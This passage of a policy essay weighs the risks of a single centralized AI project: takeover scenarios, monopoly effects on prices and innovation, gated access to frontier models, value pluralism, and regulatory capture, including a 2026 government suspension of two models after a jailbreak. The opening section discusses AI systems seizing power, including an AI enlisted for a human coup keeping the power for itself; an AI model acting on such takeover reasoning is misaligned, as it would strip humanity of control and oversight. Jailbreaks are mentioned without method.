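The acceptable risk of entrenched control depends on how bad that control would be. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work 80,000 Hours draws on, classes an "enforced" dystopia that humanity can never escape as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because both destroy humanity's long-term potential. People would still be alive in such a dystopia, but they would never achieve most of what they otherwise could have.

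Putting extinction and an entrenched regime in one category does not make them equally bad. If life under the regime were worth living, most people would prefer it to extinction, and a regime that fell after ten thousand years would leave time for something better. If the regime kept vast numbers of people in misery, it could be worse than extinction. Some people fear dictatorship less than cheap weapons of mass destruction because a rich and mildly benevolent ruler might give everyone a comfortable life at almost no cost. But they are relying on the goodwill of a ruler nobody can remove. They also consider only comfort, and a comfortable population may still have lost the ability to correct the ruler's moral mistakes.

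AI takeover is harder to rank, since it wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because current models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and humans have more often benefited from behaving badly. But it acknowledges that future systems could be less nice, because they will have more training for economically valuable work and proportionally less for being helpful, honest and harmless.

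A well-behaved AI would probably not take over, however, so the average AI is the wrong comparison. In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter accepts that AI values may be better on average but notes that they are far more uncertain. Suppose values are scored so that higher scores are better, with people averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and AI systems averaging 0.5 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the people who do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.9, so the AI systems that take over have worse values even though AI values are better on average.

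That calculation uses the same cutoff for people and AIs, which may be too generous to people. Those who seize countries tend to be unusually ruthless, whereas an AI might take over because of an odd goal that involved no cruelty. Another commenter, in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalls that several people on the forum had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. A human dictator would probably value some things that other people value, such as friendship or beauty, while an AI might value nothing that a person would recognize. The present evidence doesn't justify much confidence in either ranking.

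A single project that made human coups easier could also raise the risk of AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with the power to carry it out, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. An estimate that treats the two risks as separate would leave out this added risk.

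## What is lost when competition and pluralism shrink

A single project could do harm even if nobody used it to seize power. With no competitors, it might innovate less and charge more. People outside it might get worse AI, or none. Fewer values would shape the systems, and the project might make honest mistakes that no independent group could catch.

### Prices and innovation

Suppose, as an invented example, that a task costs an AI company $2 to run, the most any customer would pay for it is $20, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A monopolist would maximize its profit by charging $11. In the standard economic model of a few competing sellers, *n* firms charge (20 + 2*n*)/(*n* + 1) dollars, which is $5 for five firms. Merging the five into one would therefore raise the price from $5 to $11 and cut use by 40%.

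A single project would not have to charge the monopoly price. If its government made it sell at cost, for $2, it would serve more people than the five firms did. It would also pay for one large training run instead of five. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that the project could later change that policy.

The effect on innovation is harder to estimate, since nobody can observe the inventions that a monopoly prevented. Economists have studied cases in which outsiders suddenly gained access to technology that one organization had controlled. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) examines the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit through a consent decree, agreeing to license all its existing patents for free and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents,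 for which Bell had charged licensees 1% to 6% of their sales.

The researchers counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, as a rough measure of how much people built on them. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations before 1949. Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1954. From 1955, when companies could foresee the settlement, until 1960, Bell's patents received 17% more citations than they otherwise would have. Citations from individual inventors and young, small firms rose by 32%, and those from everyone else by only 6%. Companies that already had licensing deals with Bell, such as General Electric, did not start citing its patents more, which suggests that the settlement caused the change.

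Watzinger and colleagues found no such gain in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so free patents were of little use to rival manufacturers. A single AI project could cause the same problem if it sold its own software as well as access to its model. Other software companies might get the model cheaply and still lose, because the project could give its own products the newest version or more prominent placement.

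*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) studied a shorter monopoly. The public Human Genome Project posted its data for anyone to use, while a private company, Celera, sold access to the genes it had sequenced first. Drug companies reportedly paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year, and anyone who wanted to develop a commercial product from its data had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost control of each gene when the public project sequenced it too, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

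By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, which explains part of the gap. After adjusting for how much scientists had already written about each gene, Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

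Williams also compared Celera genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications each year, but less was still known about the genes freed in 2003. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year of Celera's control.

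This evidence has limits even within genetics. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later innovation. The 2012 study also does not address whether Celera was good for science overall. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced that it would sequence the genome within three years, and many observers credited Celera with the change. If they were right, competition sped up the public project, although Celera's restrictions slowed later research.

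Both natural experiments measure what happens when an organization keeps others from using its technology. They don't measure what happens when separate developers merge, because the 1956 decree did not break up Bell and Williams took Celera's entry as given. They are therefore more useful for deciding how a single AI project should treat outsiders than for deciding whether to create one. The losses would probably be much smaller if the project sold cheap access to everyone and did not compete with its customers.

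Bell's breakup in 1984 is a closer test because it changed the structure of the industry. A court settlement separated the local telephone companies from Bell's factories, laboratories and long-distance service. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that American telecommunications patents then rose by 19% (margin of error 7% to 31%) compared with similar technologies. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, but its number of top inventions did not fall. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's factories in 1982 and 58% in 1986.

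The breakup did not create competing local networks, so it was not simply the reverse of merging AI laboratories. It most resembles changing an AI project that sells finished products into one that only trains models for other companies to adapt. Hadshar and Davidson describe the second kind of project as a good version of centralization. Bell's history also suggests that a government might be slow to correct a bad version. The Justice Department wanted to break up Bell in 1949, but the Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories, lobbied against it, and the breakup came 35 years later.

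Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may count slower progress as a benefit. Suppose the world loses one year of AI's benefits from a one-year delay, and would lose the equivalent of 50 years from a catastrophe. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. If the world would lose 1,000 years from a catastrophe, the threshold falls to a tenth of a percentage point.

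However, a single project might slow useful applications without slowing the development of dangerous capabilities. The Bell and Celera studies measure what outsiders build on an existing technology, such as diagnostic tests, and losing that work would not necessarily delay the next frontier model. A project with larger training runs, like the one MacAskill proposes, could reach dangerous capabilities sooner while closing its models to outsiders who might have studied their safety or used them to develop medicines. People worried about catastrophe should therefore not assume that a merger would slow progress unless it comes with a limit on the project's own speed.

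### Access to the best models

AI companies already decide who may use their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including large technology, security and financial firms, and later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In June it began offering the next model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse. Approved organizations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed.

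Fable 5's safeguards use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check each request. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic admitted at launch that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

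Some people lose far more than that average. If biologists and security specialists accounted for 4% of sessions and the classifiers intervened in every one of theirs, the average would still be below 5%. Anthropic did send most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that the company's public models also blocked most cybersecurity work, and offered vetted security teams three levels of wider access.

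Anthropic had strong safety reasons for these limits. A request to find a flaw in a program may be worded the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Approving known organizations lets defenders and medical researchers use such abilities without making them available to everyone.

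The restrictions also loosened fairly quickly. Anthropic released a public version less than three months after saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In November it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic said the new safeguards were as strong as the old ones (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). It also cut the price to $8 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that a user sends and $40 per million that the model writes, a fifth less than Fable 5's price (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

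Competition may have contributed to both changes, because a company that blocks too many harmless requests or charges too much will lose customers. A single project would have less reason to block fewer harmless requests. An organization it turned away could not apply to another developer, and a small hospital or foreign university might wait a long time for approval.

One decision can cut off every user of a model, as happened in June. About a week after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend access to both, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. A jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, had prompted the order. Both models were back by July 1, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that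 a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

During the suspension, Anthropic's customers could still use other companies' models. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the order would have left them all with older AI. Supporters of centralization see this as partly an advantage, because a government that discovers a dangerous flaw may want to stop everyone at once. But hospitals and power companies that relied on the only frontier model would all lose it at once, so the government might also hesitate to give the order.

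Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects to this kind of gatekeeping even when several companies do it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced research and which questions they may pursue. His main example is a policy that let Anthropic silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make that decision.

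A public project might answer that objection, since an elected government has a better claim to make such decisions than a company. But researchers would depend more on permission to do frontier work. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would share frontier-scale computing power and publish their work. He concedes it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes it would explore methods they overlook. A single project with a legal monopoly on frontier training would rule out much of this research, unless it lent the commons its own chips and models.

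Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who works on AI safety, makes a more political case in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He accepts that the risks are real but argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or a well-behaved AI. He writes that governments have often used threats, some of them real, to justify taking away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was watching actual terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. Barak thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case.

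These comparisons are a good warning against accepting a restriction just because someone cites a real danger to justify it. They are less useful for judging a danger that could kill billions of people, because Americans could later recognize and reverse the excesses of McCarthyism, but nobody could reverse such a catastrophe. Barak advises testing both how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work. Tiered access does fairly well on that test if companies keep measuring false alarms and relaxing the rules, but it would do badly if an emergency restriction became permanent.

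### Mistakes that nobody else can catch

Konwinski also argues for wide participation on safety grounds. He writes that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. A laboratory's staff may all share an assumption. Outsiders who trained differently, or who have different reasons for examining the work, are more likely to question it.

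In one small example, Anthropic's testers and an outside bounty program that ran for more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. The UK's AI Security Institute then made progress toward one during a brief first look. The institute does not sell a competing model, so a project with no rivals could still get this kind of check if it gave independent testers enough access and could not stop them from reporting their findings.

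Outside testers are a weaker substitute for separate developers when the whole approach is mistaken. They can show that a model fails a test, but they usually cannot train another frontier model by a different method to see whether it does better. Separate developers can make that comparison if they share enough about their methods. A fault in the only frontier model would also affect all its users at once, much as grounding the Space Shuttle once delayed American launches.

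Medicine and aviation support only part of what Konwinski wants, because both industries depend on licensing. Anyone may criticize an aircraft's design, but an airline needs a regulator's approval to carry passengers in it. These examples are good evidence for giving many researchers access to AI models to look for faults, but poor evidence that everyone should be free to build and release a frontier model.

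### Whose values shape AI

Developers' values affect what an AI system refuses to do, whose interests it considers, and how it answers moral questions. The simplest argument for pluralism is fairness, because people who must live with a powerful system have a reasonable claim to some influence over it. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer*, warn that centralized development could produce an AGI with a narrow set of moral views that do not represent everyone it affects. They work for a company that builds decentralized AI, but the concern does not depend on their commercial interest.

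Pluralism may also help people discover that they are wrong. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an unpopular opinion may be true, or partly true, and that people learn from seeing others live differently. Many societies once accepted slavery, and its opponents needed somewhere to speak, organize and show that an economy could work without it. Morality today probably contains serious mistakes too. If a single project trained every frontier system to share the developers' views, the systems might repeat those mistakes in schools, courts and private advice, and later generations might find the mistakes harder to notice.

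This kind of correction requires someone to hold a better view, put it into practice where others can see the results, and persuade them to change. A single project could prevent the second step even without silencing anyone. For example, critics who thought its models gave too little weight to animals could publish essays saying so, but could not build a frontier system that behaved differently.

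Pluralism does not guarantee that the better view will win. A moral mistake is harder to recognize than an aircraft crash because it may please most customers. Some additional developers will also have worse values than the first, and a few might build systems that help people commit atrocities. The argument from error correction is therefore strongest for moral questions on which societies can safely experiment and change course. It gives little reason to let more people build a system that could cause an irreversible disaster.

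Competing firms may not supply much pluralism anyway. They train their models on much of the same text, hire from one another, sell to the same customers and try to avoid the same scandals. Five companies might all end up selling polite assistants with the moral views common among well-educated Californians.

A statistical formula helps show how much this matters. If the errors of *n* groups have a correlation of *r*, averaging the groups' judgements removes as much error as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent groups. Five firms with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while two firms with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 1.7. Merging the five similar firms would lose less independent judgement than merging the two different ones, even though it would eliminate four firms instead of one. These correlations are invented, and nobody has a good measurement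 of the real ones for moral judgements.

Having more firms can still increase variety. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted how many of the patent office's narrow technical categories received at least one patent a year, and found that after the Bell breakup, telecommunications had about 9% more active categories than comparable fields. But this is evidence about variety in engineering, and firms with different technical approaches may still have the same moral views.

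Decentralized decision-making does not guarantee variety. Clifton and colleagues favour organizations whose members vote through a blockchain, a shared public record that no single member controls. But they cite an informal survey of 422 participants in such organizations, 79% of whom were men aged 20 to 40. Thousands of voters of similar age and background could easily miss the same moral problem.

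A better question may be how many independent institutions can influence a developer. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes the writer Alex Chalmers, who argues that freedom has only ever required power to be "answerable to more than one authority at a time", not to be small. Chalmers would let professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern the use of AI in their own fields, and leave matters such as the security of model weights to governments. A medical association, for example, could set rules that developers had to meet for AI in medicine. Chalmers admits that this would not increase the number of companies making the most powerful models.

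By that standard, a single project could be more pluralistic than several companies. It might let hundreds of organizations adapt its model to different moral and religious traditions, under rules the project could not change alone, while five companies each offered one standard personality. But a single project would weaken employees, who now help restrain developers. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees petitioned the company over military uses of its technology, and it gave up a contract. Employees have more influence when they can threaten to join a competitor, which a single project's staff could not do.

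Companies with nearly identical values today can diverge later. New owners, new customers or a public argument might lead one of them to try something different. Merging five similar firms could therefore reduce pluralism only slightly in the first year but much more over several decades, especially if the law prevented anyone from starting a new firm.

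## How licensing and industry agreements can be captured

If a law lets only approved companies develop frontier AI, someone has to decide which companies to approve. The companies already at the frontier have the most to gain from influencing that decision, and they know the most about the technology. Regulatory capture can therefore happen without bribery or even bad faith.

In the classic account of capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Industries seek regulation because the state can help them in ways no firm can manage alone, by paying subsidies, fixing prices, holding back substitute products and keeping out newcomers.

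Capture begins when the companies that gain from a rule have much more reason to fight over it than the people who pay for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing rule keeps new AI companies out and lets four existing ones raise their prices, costing each of 200 million customers $60 a year. Together the customers lose $12 billion a year, and each company gains up to $3 billion. A company would readily spend $50 million a year on lobbyists to keep such a rule. A customer who spent a day fighting it would probably lose time worth more than the $60 the rule costs them each year.

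Regulators who judge frontier models also depend on developers for expertise, and may hope to work for one later. They can come to see problems as the industry does, even if no one asks for a favour. An agency's mission can also lead it to side with the industry, as happened at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Obeying a rule often costs a small firm as much as a large one. If testing and paperwork cost $40 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $500 million spends 8%. A large company can therefore gain from a costly rule even if it supports the rule sincerely.

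### Forty years without a new trunk airline

Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. When Congress created the system in 1938, the 16 existing trunk airlines (the main long-distance carriers) received their certificates more or less automatically. A newcomer had to show that it was fit to fly and that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. Airlines already serving the route could argue at the hearing that another airline wasn't needed.

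The board admitted no new trunk airlines between 1938 and 1978. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy found that 79 companies applied to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974, and that the board approved none of them. Mergers meanwhile reduced the number of trunk airlines from 16 to 10. The board did let small local carriers serve minor routes, where they posed little threat to the trunk airlines.

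Airlines that flew only within California or only within Texas were outside the board's control, and they charged roughly half as much as the trunk airlines did over similar distances. They had to meet federal safety standards too, so those standards do not explain the trunk airlines' higher fares.

The case also shows the limits of Stigler's theory. The protected airlines never became very profitable, because they competed for passengers with extra flights and better meals, which used up much of what they gained from high fares. They also eventually lost their protection, though only after passengers had paid those fares for decades. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the board's chairman in 1977, began opening routes to competition, and Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 although most of the large airlines had opposed it.

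Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes modelling AI regulation on a different aviation agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe, not whether passengers need another airline. If an AI licence depended only on a safety test, the regulator couldn't turn newcomers away as unneeded, as the board did. But incumbents could still gain a similar advantage if they persuaded the regulator to define safety as whatever they already do.

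### The licensing debate of 2023

Serious debate about the capture of AI regulation began in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce the standards. One enforcement option was to require a licence to release frontier models, and potentially to develop them. OpenAI openly favoured licensing that year (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

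A third of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations, which made the paper easy to criticize. However, Anderljung and colleagues themselves named centralization and regulatory capture among the risks of their proposals. They presented licensing as something to consider, and warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Anderljung and colleagues had thanked for feedback, gave the fullest reply in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology on the planet, so it might become the most powerful group in the world, and everyone who wanted power would try to control it. He also argued that licensed companies would keep the full models for themselves and sell the public a restricted service, and would then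 know far more than the governments supervising them.

Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI and leave development alone. He reasoned that a model is only a mathematical function, so it cannot harm anybody until someone uses it. This is the weakest part of his case, because a developer uses a model inside the laboratory long before releasing it, and a thief can take it as soon as training ends. A rule that applied only to uses in hospitals or power stations would come too late for either danger.

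His warning about the board is stronger, but high costs have since been enough to concentrate the industry without a licence. The United States has only about five frontier developers, though it still has no general licence for training AI. A licence might still make the concentration harder to reverse, since costs can fall without a political decision, while abolishing a licensing board would require either its agreement or its defeat in Congress.

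### Channels of influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. These were the channels that the experts named most often:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
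| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious people and firms | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They worried less about Howard's fear, a strong licensing board that serves incumbents. The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law, and 17 people is a small sample. Still, the counts suggest looking for capture early, when someone writes the first draft.

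OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied first drafts of AI regulation in June 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on June 2, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) observes that policymakers in Washington were looking for an approach when a frontier developer offered them a complete one.

Anthropic followed about a week later with its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework would apply only to developers that trained models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and hire an independent evaluator to review them.

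These thresholds would spare most small firms the costs that make regulation a barrier to entry. They would also leave a gap in safety, because a company with $300 million in revenue and a research budget of $800 million could train a model of any size without coming under the rules.

The framework proposed some safeguards against capture. To counter "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator, it suggested that the government license evaluators, rate them, and assign them at random in high-stakes cases. It also offered several ways to let an agency block dangerous models while limiting the agency's discretion, such as requiring it to go to court or to treat all equally capable models alike.

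### The June takedown

The government used none of those safeguards when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after Anthropic released them. Anthropic had told officials about the release several times in advance and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and that officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5,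 and a letter imposing export controls followed shortly after five o'clock.

The letter barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it shut both models off for everyone by ten that evening.

Anthropic and government officials give different accounts of the hours before the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. David Sacks said Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both accounts could be largely true, because Anthropic thought the problem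 was minor and told officials so.

The technical evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied most of it. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

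The legal basis was doubtful too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export controls for publicly available AI systems. LawAI's commentary argues that even if the decision was right, the government should not have had to improvise it without due process for the company.

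Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who usually oppose AI regulation, also objected. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026), they say unexplained orders will make every lab delay new models because none can know when the next order will come.

There is no good evidence that a rival captured the government in June. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the takedown, and Axios does not name the other companies that called. But the episode shows how easily an informal veto could benefit a rival. A few phone calls helped take a company's best products off the market for almost three weeks, and officials held no hearing and applied no published standard.

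An informal veto also gives officials power over the companies. One person familiar with the events described them to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime" that would teach companies not to cross the White House. The administration had already fought Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied any connection, but no outsider could check. If there was a connection, the state was using a safety power to discipline a firm for unrelated reasons, which is the opposite of capture.

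The settlement made the government more dependent on the industry. To help restore access, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. These are sensible steps, because the companies understand jailbreaks better than anyone else. But if officials adopt the scale, the firms they regulate will have written the standard for when the government should intervene.

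### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal lobbying, said lawmakers had asked what its framework would look like as legislation. The lawmakers needed a text and Anthropic had people who could write one, which is how dependence on expertise usually works.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft kept the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million, and would have let courts halt a model for 45 days. To obtain a halt, the Commerce Department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc,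 2026). The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's bill much weaker and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than under existing law. Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves and let the laboratories pay them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether auditors remained independent,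 according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

That criticism is hard to answer because Anthropic had warned of evaluator shopping four months earlier and proposed remedies that the draft left out. The company had also said in June that governments needed more power to block models than current law or any bill before Congress provided, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

The high bar for blocking a model is easier to defend. Anthropic had just lost its two best models on 90 minutes' notice, and a judge might have asked for better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He would pair that power with a quick way to challenge it in court. His solution seems better than either the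 June order or the draft. Anthropic's own framework had included a similar emergency order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic first defended the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies". Cimino then conceded several points in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was "probably time" to reconsider them. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking models but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He added that the draft would leave export controls in place, which means it would not have prevented a repeat of what happened in June.

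The leak allowed some of the public scrutiny that a hearing should provide. Critics found the weak provisions within days, and the company agreed to change some of them. This could not have happened if the text had stayed confidential until a member of Congress introduced it.

### Agreements among the companies

Companies can also restrict competition without a regulator by agreeing among themselves. Suppose four AI companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, largely to avoid losing customers to one another. If they agreed to train new models half as often, each would save $10 billion a year, and customers would pay the same price but wait twice as long for improvements. The same agreement might also make a catastrophe less likely by giving safety researchers more time. Someone reading the agreement could not tell from its text which of these results the companies wanted.

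Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier proposed evaluators inside every laboratory, common rules for AI companies in democracies, and coordination with China. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. The plan would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf also doubts that evaluators based at a laboratory could stay independent, because if they earned a fraction of what its staff did, they would soon apply for jobs there. He notes that bank supervisors manage to work inside banks because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines.

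His point about evaluators is persuasive, but his claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair. That claim fits the voluntary parts of the September plan. In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block models. He also warned that companies can grow strong enough to capture the state, as the East India Company did.

The request for a waiver drew more suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. On September 18, days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

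The subscribers will probably need more evidence than public statements, because American antitrust law punishes agreements and rivals may independently hold the same opinion. A signed pact to slow down would be much riskier for the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition and said such arguments belonged before Congress.

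Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned for laws against truckers, the US Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability, even when its purpose is to harm competitors. Antitrust law therefore restrains AI companies from agreeing among themselves to slow development, even if that might be good for everyone, but does little to stop them from jointly seeking a licensing law that shuts out newcomers.

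A full exemption from antitrust law may not be necessary. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They are not a representative sample, but their preference makes sense. Regulators could tell companies in guidance that they may share test results and accident reports, while leaving courts free to punish price-fixing. Guidance would give less protection to an agreement on the speed of development, which pacing requires. For pacing, a law that officials enforce on every developer would be safer than a waiver, because the companies would not control its terms.

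### Blocking rivals and weakening safety

People accuse Anthropic of capture for opposite reasons. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted too much regulation. A year later, safety advocates thought its draft bill asked for too little. The two complaints call for different remedies:

| | Capture that blocks rivals | Capture that weakens safety |
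|---|---|---|
| What incumbents seek | Costly or slow approval for newcomers | Easy tests and a high bar for intervention |
| Who loses | Customers and would-be competitors | Anyone a dangerous model could harm |
| Warning sign | Newcomers must prove that the market needs them | Firms choose and pay their own examiners |
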